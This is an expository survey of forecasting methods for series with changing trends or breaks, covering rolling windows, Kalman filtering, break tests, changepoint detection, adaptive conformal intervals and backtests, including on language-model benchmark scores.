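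Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, allow longer horizons and regressions on other variables. Their method assumes that the coefficients change smoothly. They use all the data if a test can't reject constant coefficients. Otherwise they estimate today's coefficients from a preliminary window, with a regression whose coefficients can change linearly over time. They then pick the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the one from those estimates. The estimates can stand in for the true coefficients because this regression has less bias at the end of the sample.

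In their theory, the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of observations in the record. For a window of R observations, the squared bias from smooth change is proportional to (R/T)² and the variance is proportional to 1/R, so their sum is smallest when R³ is proportional to T². This result assumes that the total change over the record stays fixed as T grows, as it would if the forecaster measured the same history more finely. If she instead waits for more months of data while the drift continues at the same speed, she has no reason to lengthen her window.

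Inoue and colleagues consider no window shorter than 1.5 × T^(2/3) or 20 observations, whichever is larger. With 36 months of data, the shortest window is therefore 20 months, which would include AI models several generations old. Thirteen observations are too few for any window. They ran their simulations with 100 and 200 observations, so there is little reason to trust the method on a few dozen. They also say that they did not design it for outliers, and that a single window may suit a forecasting model badly if its coefficients change in different ways.

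*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) instead describes a method for finding the longest window in which any shift is still negligible. The method keeps a longer window unless it performs significantly worse than shorter ones. Differences are rarely significant in a short series, so this rule would tend to keep old data. A forecaster with many short series of the same kind, such as scores on thirty benchmarks, could choose the single decay rate that minimizes their combined error. This gives her more errors on which to base the choice, but only makes sense if the series change at similar speeds relative to their noise.

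### State-space models

A state-space model starts from an account of how the series changes, and the weights follow from it. The simplest is the local-level model:

observation = true level + noise

next true level = true level + random change

The noise has variance σ² and the random change has variance qσ², so q is the ratio of real change to noise. The forecaster never sees the true level. She estimates it with the Kalman filter, a procedure that updates the estimate and its uncertainty after every observation. If her estimate has variance Pσ² before a new observation arrives, the steps are:

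K = P/(P + 1)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

next P = K + q

K is the Kalman gain, the weight on the new observation. The gap between the observation and the old estimate has variance (P + 1)σ², and K is the share of that variance that comes from error in the old estimate. If the old estimate was precise, most of the gap is probably noise in the observation, so K is small. The update reduces the variance of the estimate to Kσ², and the next random change adds qσ².

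After enough observations, K and P stop changing. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, derive the constant gain by substituting P = K + q into the first step:

K² + qK − q = 0

Once the local-level model reaches its steady state, its update is new estimate = K × observation + (1 − K) × old estimate, which is simple exponential smoothing with α = K. Substituting this formula for the old estimate repeatedly gives the observation from j months earlier a weight of K(1 − K)ʲ, so the decay is 1 − K. For a decay of 0.8, K is 0.2 and q is 0.05, so typical monthly changes in the level are about 22% of the noise's standard deviation.

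Solving the equation for other values of q gives the table. The effective sample size works out as √(1 + 4/q).

| Ratio of real change to noise, q | Gain K | Decay | Half-life (months) | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 21.9 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

A forecaster can use the table to check whether her half-life is plausible. For a benchmark whose scores vary by two points on repeated tests, a one-month half-life implies that true monthly changes are typically about 1.4 points. This check is useful when she has too little data to estimate q, as is usual in AI.

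In short series, the full Kalman filter also differs from its steady state. With q = 0.05 and no prior knowledge of the level, the gain is 1 for the first observation, then 0.51, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, and it does not come within 0.01 of its final value until the ninth. An easy mistake with a dozen data points is to start simple exponential smoothing at the first observation and use α = 0.2 throughout, which leaves 41% of the weight on that observation after five months. The Kalman filter puts 17% on it, and exponential weights that add up to one put 12%. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that the difference between the Kalman filter and these exponential weights fades as the series grows.

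The filter can also adjust for missing data and differences in precision. In a month without data, P rises by q, so the next observation gets more weight. After five missed months, the gain in the example is 0.33 instead of 0.20. If an evaluator reports one score with four times the usual noise variance, the forecaster replaces the 1 in the first step with 4, and the gain for that score falls to 0.06. The filter also gives a variance for each forecast. With q = 0.05, this is 1.25σ² for next month and 1.80σ² for a year ahead.

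The local-trend model adds a slope that changes at random too:

next level = level + slope + random change

next slope = slope + another random change

The local linear trend model has two ratios of real change to noise, one for the level and one for the slope, and the Kalman filter has a gain for each. In the steady state, the filter moves each estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest forecast error. Holt's method does the same, with fractions of α for the level and αβ for the slope, so it is the steady state of the filter for this model. If neither the level nor the slope changes randomly, the filter amounts to fitting a straight line to all the data.

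Forecasters used exponential smoothing for decades before it had a full theory. In *Exponential smoothing*, Gardner (2006) considers the most important theoretical advance to be a class of state-space models with a single source of error, which gave the methods a complete statistical rationale. In these models, the same random error affects the observation, the level and the slope. *Forecasting* (2020) describes state-space models as a framework that covers many kinds of model, including regressions, and notes that under weak assumptions a forecaster can rewrite a model with several sources of error as one with a single source.

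In the local-level and local-trend models, the gain K depends on the variances and the number of observations so far, but not on the observations' values. When K is 0.2, a new price gets a weight of 20% whether it is one standard deviation below the estimate or ten. Both models assume that change comes in small, regular amounts, so the estimate moves towards the new price no faster after a sudden price cut than after ordinary noise. To respond faster, the forecaster has to recognise the cut as a break.

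## Methods that detect a break and adjust to it

A forecaster can look for a break and treat the data before and after it differently, instead of discounting old data at a fixed rate. This lets her respond quickly to a sudden change, as long as she can tell it from noise.

### Tests for known and unknown dates

If she knows when the change may have happened, she can use the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. She fits her model once to all n observations and once to each side of the date, then compares the sums of squared residuals, S:

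F = ((S_all − S_split) / p) / (S_split / (n − 2p))

Here p is the number of parameters in the model. Splitting a stable series reduces the residuals only slightly, so a large F is evidence of a break. When the model is a constant mean, F is the squared difference between the averages before and after the split, divided by the estimated variance of that difference.

In the earlier example of 20 old observations, five new ones and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.5, so a measured difference of 1 gives a statistic of 4. That is just enough evidence of a break at the 5% level if she knows the noise variance, because the critical value is then 3.84, but not if she has to estimate the variance from the same 25 observations, which raises the critical value to 4.28.

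Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result from a test for a break on a chosen date may reflect a change at another time. For example, a test for a break at the launch of a famous model could be picking up a revision of the benchmark three months earlier.

A forecaster usually doesn't know the date of a break. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) traces the standard solution to Richard Quandt, who suggested in 1960 that researchers calculate the test statistic for a break at every candidate date and use the largest value. The date with the largest statistic also leaves the smallest sum of squared residuals.

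The largest of many statistics needs a higher critical value, because each date tested gives noise another chance to look like a break. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so these chances overlap, but searching more dates still raises the risk of a false break. In a long, stable series, someone who searched the middle 70% of dates and kept the critical value of 3.84 would find a break about 40% of the time. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, used 100,000 simulations to calculate the correct 5% critical values for a single parameter. They are 8.68 for the middle 70% of dates and 9.71 for the middle 90%. With the 8.68 value, the measured shift in the example would have to reach 1.47 instead of 0.98. Picking a date because the chart seems to bend there is also a search and needs the higher value.

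These values don't apply to most AI trends. Hansen (2012) states in *Structural Breaks* that the explanatory variables must be stationary, but a line fitted against time uses the date, which only goes up. Boldea and Hall recommend a bootstrap in any case. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, multiplies each residual by +1 or −1 at random, adds the results back to the line, and searches this artificial series for a break. She repeats this 400 or 1,000 times to learn how large a statistic the search produces when there is no break, and can then use the value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed as the threshold.

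Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. The forecaster first tests for any break. If she finds one, she tests one break against two, then two against three, usually up to five. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test, which keeps the chance of a false finding across the whole sequence to 5% at most. Each segment normally must contain at least 15% of the data.

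### Segmented regression with a penalty

A forecaster can also fit models with different numbers of breaks and choose between them. For a trend that bends once, the segmented model is:

value = a + b × t + c × (time since the bend, or zero before it)

The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. She tries every date for the bend and keeps the one with the smallest squared residuals. An extra bend can only improve the fit, so she needs a penalty to stop her from adding them indefinitely. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and she picks the model for which it is lowest:

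BIC = n × ln(S/n) + (number of parameters) × ln(n)

One bend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. With 25 observations, this raises the penalty by 6.4, so the bend must reduce the sum of squared residuals by at least 23%. With 13 observations, the required reduction is 33%.

The BIC is a fairly lenient standard for short series. A level shift adds two parameters, so the BIC requires a test statistic of about 2 × ln(n), which is 6.4 for 25 observations, while Andrews's 5% test requires 8.68. The BIC is stricter than his test only above about 77 observations, and few AI series are that long. Both standards assume independent residuals. If three releases in a row come from one model family that happens to suit the benchmark, their shared error can look like a break.

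Even when a break is real, its date is uncertain. In *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, Altansukh and Osborn (2021) calculate a 95% confidence interval for the date, make a forecast for each date in the interval using only the data after that date, and average the forecasts. Suppose the interval implies that between three and seven observations follow the break. If the forecasts assume a constant mean, the three most recent observations together get two-thirds of the weight, and the seventh most recent gets 3%. A large break gives a narrow interval, so the method drops data that may predate the break only when the evidence is clear. The method depends on a trustworthy interval, and Altansukh and Osborn note that the most popular kind contains the true date much less often than it should.

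### A probability for every possible break date

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, go further and give a probability to every possible time since the last break, which they call the run length. The forecaster chooses two things in advance. One is the hazard H, the chance of a break in any period. In the simplest version H is constant at 1/λ, where λ is the average number of periods between breaks. The other is a prior distribution for the parameters after a break, such as the range of plausible new means. When an observation arrives, she takes these steps:

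1. For each run length r, calculate how probable the observation was, given only the r observations in that run.
2. Multiply this by the current probability of r and by 1 − H. The result is the weight for a run length of r + 1.
3. Multiply the same two probabilities by H instead, and add up the results for all r. This is the weight for a run length of zero, meaning that the next observation starts a new run.
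4. Divide every weight by their total, so that they become probabilities.
5. Make a forecast from each run's data and average the forecasts, using these probabilities as weights.

Suppose 20 monthly readings average 0, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the forecaster is sure that no break has happened. She sets H at 2% and expects any new mean to come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The table shows the results after a few more readings.

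| New readings | Probability that a new run has begun | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 3, 3 | 90% | 2.6 |
| 3, 3, 3 | over 99% | 2.9 |
| 3, 0 | 3% | 0.2 |

One surprising reading moves the forecast only part of the way toward the new level. A second nearly completes the move, whereas a return to 0 almost reverses it. The forecaster gives the old data less weight as a break becomes more probable and restores the weight if it turns out to be a false alarm, so she never has to declare a break. The Kalman filter's fixed gain can't adjust this way.

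The results depend on her two choices. With such a wide prior for the new mean, a first reading of 1 would lower the probability of a break from 2% to 0.6%, because most new means would be further away. The method is therefore slow to detect small shifts unless she expects them. Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 for both their oil-well measurements and their daily stock returns. In a monthly AI series, that would mean one break every 21 years.

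They also assume that the parameters before and after a break are independent, so once a break is certain, the data from before it have no value. This is a strong assumption for capability trends, where the new growth rate is probably closer to the old one than a random draw would be. A forecaster could centre the prior for the new slope on the old slope, though this complicates the calculations.

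### Repairs that need no diagnosis

Two older methods skip detection. In the first, the forecaster keeps her model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. In the second, she forecasts from differences, for example by assuming that the next change will equal the last one. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, credit Hendry with recommending such difference-based models, which may be biased but are less affected by breaks.

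The table uses a hypothetical series that has grown by 2 a month and stood at 106 in month 4. In the first half of the table, the series jumps by an extra 10 in month 5 and stays on the higher path. In the second half, the extra 10 is noise that disappears the next month. Each error is the outcome minus the forecast made one month earlier.

| | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
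| **Lasting jump: outcome** | 118 | 120 | 122 | 124 |
| Error of old trend | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Error of old trend plus its latest error | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error of repeating the last change | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **One month of noise: outcome** | 118 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Error of old trend | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error of old trend plus its latest error | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Error of repeating the last change | 10 | −20 | 10 | 0 |

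After a lasting jump, adding the latest error to the forecast corrects it in one month. Repeating the last change takes a month longer because it first treats the jump as growth and projects it forward. After a month of noise, both methods make the forecast less accurate, especially repeating the last change.

Correcting a forecast every month makes it less accurate when the trend has not changed. If the old trend is right and the noise has variance σ², its forecasts have a mean squared error of σ². Adding the latest error to the forecast also adds that month's noise, which doubles the mean squared error to 2σ². Assuming the last change will repeat raises it to 6σ². After a level shift of δ, the uncorrected trend has a mean squared error of σ² + δ², so adding the latest error improves the forecast if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. Adding the average of the last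 three errors instead lowers the mean squared error to 1.33σ² when there is no shift, but takes three months to adjust fully when there is one.

Repeating the last change can capture a new slope, whereas the first method keeps the old one. However, it also multiplies the noise in that change by the horizon. For a year-ahead forecast, the mean squared error is 314σ², or a typical error of almost 18 standard deviations. Using the average change over the last six months reduces the typical error to 3.7 standard deviations, but a level shift then distorts the estimated slope for six months.

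### Intervals that widen after misses

A break also makes the forecaster's intervals wrong. To build an interval with 90% coverage by the conformal method, the forecaster finds the size that 90% of her recent errors did not exceed, then extends the interval that far above and below the forecast. This works if future errors resemble past ones, which they won't after a break.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the forecaster adjust the intervals as she goes. She keeps a working miss rate, a, which starts at 0.10, and sets each interval at the error size that a fraction 1 − a of past errors did not exceed. After each outcome she updates it:

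new a = a + γ × (0.10 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005 in their experiments. A miss therefore lowers a by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises a by 0.0005 and narrows it, so nine hits offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts:

share of misses − 0.10 = (first a − latest a) / (γT)

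The working miss rate, a, can't drift far. If it falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome can't fall outside it and a rises again. The numerator is therefore never larger than 0.9 + γ, and the share of misses approaches 10%. This guarantee is unusual because it needs no assumption about breaks, trends or noise.

The guarantee is also very weak in short series. With γ = 0.005, it keeps the share of misses after T forecasts within 181/T of 10%, which doesn't rule out missing every one of the first 200. The bound narrows to five percentage points only after 3,620 forecasts, or about three centuries of monthly ones. Raising γ to 0.1 reduces this to 200 forecasts, but two misses in a row, starting from a = 0.10, then make the interval infinite for about the next eight forecasts. Infinite intervals count as hits, so they help to meet the guarantee even though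 they give the forecaster no information.

*Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) applies the same equation to short windows, which shows why the guarantee doesn't cover the period just after a break. Suppose ten outcomes in a row miss. With γ = 0.005, a falls from 0.10 to 0.055, so the forecaster now uses the 94.5th percentile of her past errors instead of the 90th. That widens the interval very little compared with what she would need if the break tripled the size of the errors. In practice she would also add the new errors to her record, which may help more than the update rule does. If she keeps the latest 40 errors, the interval reaches the new, larger size once five of them come from after the break.

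Gibbs and Candès found coverage close to 90% for all twelve stocks they tested, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so ten misses in a row would lower the average by only about two percentage points. Coverage over short periods can be far below the long-run average. In a study by Sanchela and Anand, a wind-power model without adaptive intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 time steps, but only 54.7% in some selected 24-hour windows.

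Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, later addressed the choice of the step size γ. They run the method with eight step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.128, and favour those that have recently done well. This bounds the error over any run of forecasts of a chosen length, but they choose a length of 500. They also acknowledge the criticism that the original method may reach 90% coverage by alternating between prediction intervals that are too wide and too narrow.

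Long horizons make the delay worse, because a forecaster who predicts a year ahead has to wait a year to see her first miss. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that the update rule then splits into separate sequences. Monthly forecasts of the value twelve months later would have twelve sequences, each updated once a year. In their simulations, coverage generally fell further after a break when the shift was larger or the feedback came later. After their largest shift in the mean, coverage took between 102 and 131 steps to recover with their main settings. Part of that recovery time is an artefact of measuring coverage over the latest 100 forecasts, but their intervals clearly failed for a while after each large shift.

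In a simulation in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), adaptive intervals regained their coverage after a break mainly by getting wider overall. Widening an interval does not correct the forecast itself. If the level has shifted, the forecaster should correct the forecast first and then use the intervals to represent the remaining uncertainty.

### Late detection and false alarms

Eklund and colleagues point out that the standard tests for a break are not designed for repeated use. Someone who tests every month at a 5% significance level will eventually find a break even in a perfectly stable series. The tests also exclude the first and last 5–15% of the data. In a monthly series that began with ChatGPT's release, a 15% exclusion hides any break in the last seven months.

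A stricter alarm rule gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real break. The table shows the averages for a forecaster who knows the old mean and sees independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

| Alarm rule | Months between false alarms | Months to detect a shift of 1σ | Months to detect a shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest error exceeds 2σ | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Latest error exceeds 2.5σ | 81 | 15 | 3 |
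| Latest error exceeds 3σ | 370 | 44 | 6 |
| Accumulated errors | 465 | 10 | 4 |

For the last rule, she keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each month she adds the latest error, in standard deviations, minus 0.5. She resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative and raises the alarm when it passes 5. A second total does the same for downward shifts. This rule gives fewer false alarms than the 3σ rule and finds small shifts four times as fast, because several moderate errors in the same direction are better evidence than one large error. She still needs ten months to notice a shift of one standard deviation.

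In Eklund and colleagues' version, the forecaster adds up her errors without resetting the total and compares it with a boundary that widens over time. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long she monitors. However, *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a total that always starts from the same date can fail to detect drift.

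After an alarm, the forecaster must still decide which data to use. Eklund and colleagues treat the date of the alarm as the date of the break, wait until there are enough new data to fit a model, and then move the weight from the old model to the new one in equal steps. They chose the length of both stages arbitrarily because they had no theory to guide them. If the alarm comes ten months late, their approach also leaves ten months of good data out of the new model. Pesaran and Timmermann (1999), in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, suggest accumulating errors backwards from the newest observation to find how far back the current behaviour extends.

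A forecaster should set the threshold for declaring a break by weighing the harm from a missed break, which leaves the forecasts biased, against the harm from a false alarm, which makes her discard good data. Estimating a slope takes a longer window of data than estimating an average, so she should require stronger evidence before restarting a trend than before restarting an average.

When a forecaster combines break detection with smoothing methods, the alarm may miss a level shift, because the forecasts adapt to the new data and their errors soon shrink. It is better to run the alarm on the errors of a fixed model, even if she publishes forecasts from an adaptive one.

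### When only two or three observations follow the break

A possible break within the last few months is both the hardest case and the most common one in AI. In *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, Hännikäinen (2016) gives a rule of thumb of at least two or three observations per parameter, so a new trend line, which has two parameters, needs at least four to six. He adds that statistical agencies have revised the newest economic figures least. AI scores have a similar problem when evaluators have tested a new model on only a few benchmarks.

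Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the last two observations were above the old trend by 1 and then by 2. This could be noise, since two errors whose squares add up to at least 5 occur about 8% of the time in a stable series. It could also be a level shift of 1.5, or a slope change that adds 1 a month. Both changes fit well. Twelve months after the second observation, the series would be back on the old trend if the errors were noise, 1.5 above it after a level shift, and 14 above it after a slope change.

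A third observation isn't enough to tell a level shift from a slope change. The level shift implies an error of 1.5 and the slope change an error of 3, and noise of 1 can easily hide the difference. Two months later, the implied errors differ by 3.5.

Until then, the choice depends mostly on information outside the series. If the developer has announced a price cut, a level shift is the natural explanation, and adding the latest error to the forecast is enough. If the developer has announced a new training method that it expects to keep improving, a slope change becomes more plausible. Without such information, a forecaster can give each explanation a probability, as Adams and MacKay do for run lengths. Her year-ahead interval should be wide enough to include the slope change, even if her central forecast stays close to the old trend.

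## Simulations and backtests of the weighting methods

Knowing which methods have worked best on similar data helps a forecaster who can't tell whether her last few observations reflect noise or a lasting change. Researchers compare the methods using simulations and backtests. In a simulation, they generate the series themselves, so they know the date and size of every shift. A backtest uses real series, so the changes are realistic, but nobody knows their true dates.

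### Monitoring compared with discounting

Eklund and colleagues tested the weighting methods in both simulations and backtests. In their simplest simulation, a forecaster starts with 100 observations and predicts one period ahead, using a model that forecasts each value from the one before. The mean of the series shifts after ten periods, and she keeps forecasting for another 40. They ran this 500 times for each size of shift and divided each method's error by the error of the same model fitted to all the data. A ratio below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the model fitted to all the data.

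The table gives the size of the shift in standard deviations of the noise. "Fast" exponential weighting is the average of forecasts with decays of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and "slow" uses a decay of 0.95.

| Method | No shift | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for a break | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
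| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Slow exponential weighting | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Fast exponential weighting | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Eklund and colleagues label these numbers as ratios of root mean squared errors, but they look like ratios of mean squared errors. For a 20-period window and a mean that moves about every second period, their formulas give a mean squared error ratio of about 0.18 and a root mean squared error ratio of about 0.43, and their table shows 0.18. A ratio of 0.71 therefore probably means that the typical error fell by 16% rather than 29%.

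Averaging over windows raised the error by 1% when nothing had changed and lowered it by 21% after the largest shift in the table. Slow exponential weighting raised the error slightly more when there was no shift, but lowered it more after the largest one. Fast exponential weighting was a poor choice, since it raised the error by 25% when there was no shift and did no better than the slow version even after a large one.

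Monitoring never did worse than using all the data in these simulations, but it hardly helped unless the shift was large. This is partly because Eklund and colleagues have the forecaster wait five periods after an alarm and then phase in the new model over 20 periods (as in the table) or 60. The test ends 40 periods after the shift, so in the 60-period version the old model would still have about 40% of the weight at the end, even if the forecaster had noticed the shift immediately. A quicker switch might have gained more, but it would have relied on a model fitted to very few observations.

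When shifts recur, the ranking of the methods changes and depends on whether the shifts accumulate. In one experiment, each shift started from the level the last one had reached, so the mean drifted further and further from where it began. In another, each shift drew a new intercept from the same fixed range. With shifts about every ten periods and a range of 0.8 in either direction, fast exponential weighting had a ratio of 0.47 in the first experiment and 1.16 in the second, while averaging over windows had 0.65 and 0.99. The forecasting model also differed between the experiments, but the main reason for the change in ranking is that old data describe levels the series has left behind if shifts accumulate, but are still informative if the series keeps returning to the same range. Shifts in the best capability score to date clearly accumulate, though its growth rate may well keep returning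 to the same range.

The real data were 94 British and 97 American quarterly series ending in 2008, such as output, wages and interest rates. The table shows the average error ratio in each test period. Monitoring and the rolling window use 40 quarters.

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
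| Rolling window | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Slow exponential | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Fast exponential | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

Averaging over windows helped mostly with the British series. It was significantly better than using all the data for 17 of them in the first period and 22 in the second. In the first American period it was significantly better for none and significantly worse for 12. The most likely explanation is that the American series were more stable, since tests on the whole record found breaks in 33 of the British series and only six of the American ones. A forecaster could not have run those tests at the time, though, and would have had to guess whether a series was stable.

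If these ratios are also of mean squared errors, averaging reduced the typical British error by only 4–5%. In the last American period, fast exponential weighting had a median ratio of 1.10, but for one series its error was almost 16 times that of the full-sample model. Monitoring was much safer on the British series, where its worst ratio was 1.05.

Monitoring may be more useful when fitting a model takes a lot of computing. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that the bank ING uses to predict the processor and memory use of its servers two weeks ahead. The bank refits the model every month, which takes a lot of computing when there are many machines. The study found that refitting only when a detector signalled a change in the data was about as accurate as regular refitting in most cases, but that regular refitting was better where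 the data changed quickly. The test was small, covering 16 series over nine months. It also suggests that monitoring does worst when the data change quickly, which is when a forecaster would most want it.

### How often a detected break matters

A forecaster who tests for breaks has to decide which ones to act on. Boot and Pick compared the standard test for a break at an unknown date with their own, which looks only for breaks large enough to be worth modelling. They forecast 130 monthly American series one month ahead from 1970 to 2015, each time fitting the model to the latest 120 months.

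With a model that uses only the previous month's value, the standard test found a break in 21.9% of the windows and Boot and Pick's test found one in 10.2%. With a model that uses the previous six months, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. So by Boot and Pick's criterion, about half to two-thirds of the breaks that the standard test found were too small or too uncertain to use.

Acting on fewer breaks also gave better forecasts. In windows where at least one of the tests found a break, forecasts that relied on Boot and Pick's test had a mean squared error 5% lower on average with the simpler model and 7% lower with the other. The reduction was largest for interest rates and exchange rates (12% and 15%). For prices, it was only 3% with the simpler model.

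The two tests' results differed most in calm periods. In the late 1980s, the standard test found breaks in many series where Boot and Pick's test found none that mattered for forecasting. After the 2008 financial crisis, both tests found about the same number. From 2010, Boot and Pick's test found far fewer, while the standard test continued to find breaks. By then the crisis was no longer at the end of the window, and an older break has to be larger to be worth modelling.

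These results support a higher threshold for acting on a break, but they don't show that acting on breaks beats ignoring them. Boot and Pick compare their forecasts with those of a forecaster who trusts the standard test, but they don't report how well one who always used the full 120 months would have done. They also discarded all data more than ten years old before testing for breaks. Some series differed greatly from the average, with up to 70% of the windows containing a break that mattered for some labour-market and consumption series.

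### One level shift, three ways of using history

Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, isolated the effect of a single shift more cleanly. They generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations each, then generated the same series again with one level shift of three times the typical standard deviation. Before the shift, the two versions are identical to the last digit, so any difference in forecast error comes from the shift. They repeated this for five sets of series and forecast the last 18 months with three methods:

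- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.
- AutoETS chooses automatically among exponential smoothing models and fits the choice to the whole history.
- NHITS is a neural network that, in this test, sees only the latest 18 months.

Errors are relative to Seasonal Naive's average error on the earlier part of each undisturbed series. Without a shift, the error was 1.01 for Seasonal Naive, 0.81 for AutoETS and 0.72 for NHITS. The table shows how much the shift added to the error.

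| Shift relative to the forecast date | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Seasonal Naive's added error comes from forecasts that repeat a value from the old level, and it is almost exactly proportional to their number. Six months after the shift, 12 of the 18 forecasts repeat such a value and the added error is 1.14. One month after the shift, 17 do and the added error is 1.62. Once a full year has passed, none do, so the shift adds no error.

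More surprisingly, AutoETS recovered fastest even though it uses all 126 months before the forecast date. With six months of new data, its error was only 19% higher than without the shift, whereas the error of NHITS had almost tripled. Using only recent data guarantees that old data will eventually do no harm, but it doesn't make a method good at using the few new observations it has. AutoETS can adjust how heavily it weights recent data, and a large shift in the record probably makes it adapt faster. That would also explain why its error was still about 9% higher than normal six years after a shift.

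All three methods failed badly a month after the shift, and none could have had data on a shift that came after the forecast date. The figure for NHITS at 18 months is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23. Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, the company that develops the SynForecast software, but this matters little because the results follow so directly from what each method uses. A bigger limitation is that they tested only one size of shift, which was very large. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the same quick adjustment could easily do more harm than good.

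### Language models on dated questions

The tests described so far used economic or artificial data. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a similar comparison on the scores of 13 language models with published weights, from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. Six can also reason at length before answering, and the paper counts that mode as a separate model, for a total of 19. Each model answered questions from 12 datasets in which every item has a date, such as the year of a patent, a court decision or a medical abstract.

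For every model and dataset, Thomas and colleagues grouped the scores by the date of the questions and predicted each score from the earlier ones. They also used published LiveCodeBench results for 28 other models on 1,055 programming problems, released from May 2023 to April 2025 and sorted by month. The table shows the mean absolute error in points on a 100-point scale. Chronos-2 is a general forecasting model pretrained on many other time series.

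| Forecast of the next score | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.7 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.8 |

The persistence forecast, which repeats the latest score, had 35% less error than the all-time average for yearly scores, 20% less for monthly scores and 45% less on LiveCodeBench. This matters because a benchmark score that pools old and new questions is normally the all-time average.

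For monthly scores on the 12 datasets, exponential smoothing reduced the error by a further 21% relative to persistence. Monthly scores are noisier than yearly ones because they are based on fewer questions, and averaging a few recent months removes some of that noise. On LiveCodeBench, scores changed so much from month to month that smoothing did not help.

A model may have seen LiveCodeBench's older problems during training, in which case its score would fall on newer ones simply because it had not memorised them. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, persistence still had 39% less error than the average. When they cut every month to 32 problems to make the monthly scores equally precise, the advantage was 37%. Memorised answers and uneven precision across months therefore account for only a small part of persistence's advantage.

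How quickly scores went out of date depended heavily on the task. On LiveCodeBench, counting related models as one, the average error rose from 8.2 points for one-month-old scores to 18.7 for twelve-month-old scores. On the 12 datasets, even the 90th-percentile error grew by only 2.5 points between one month and 48. A single half-life for all AI benchmarks would therefore be far too long for some and far too short for others.

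A smaller forecast error doesn't always lead to a better choice of model. For yearly scores, choosing the model with the best latest score (persistence) found the true winner more often than choosing by the all-time average. For monthly scores, persistence found the winner less often, even though its forecasts were more accurate. This is because all models do badly in a month of hard questions, which affects forecast accuracy but not the models' order. After Thomas and colleagues removed this shared effect, persistence's monthly advantage shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's was still 23%. So a buyer comparing models should smooth scores over several recent months.

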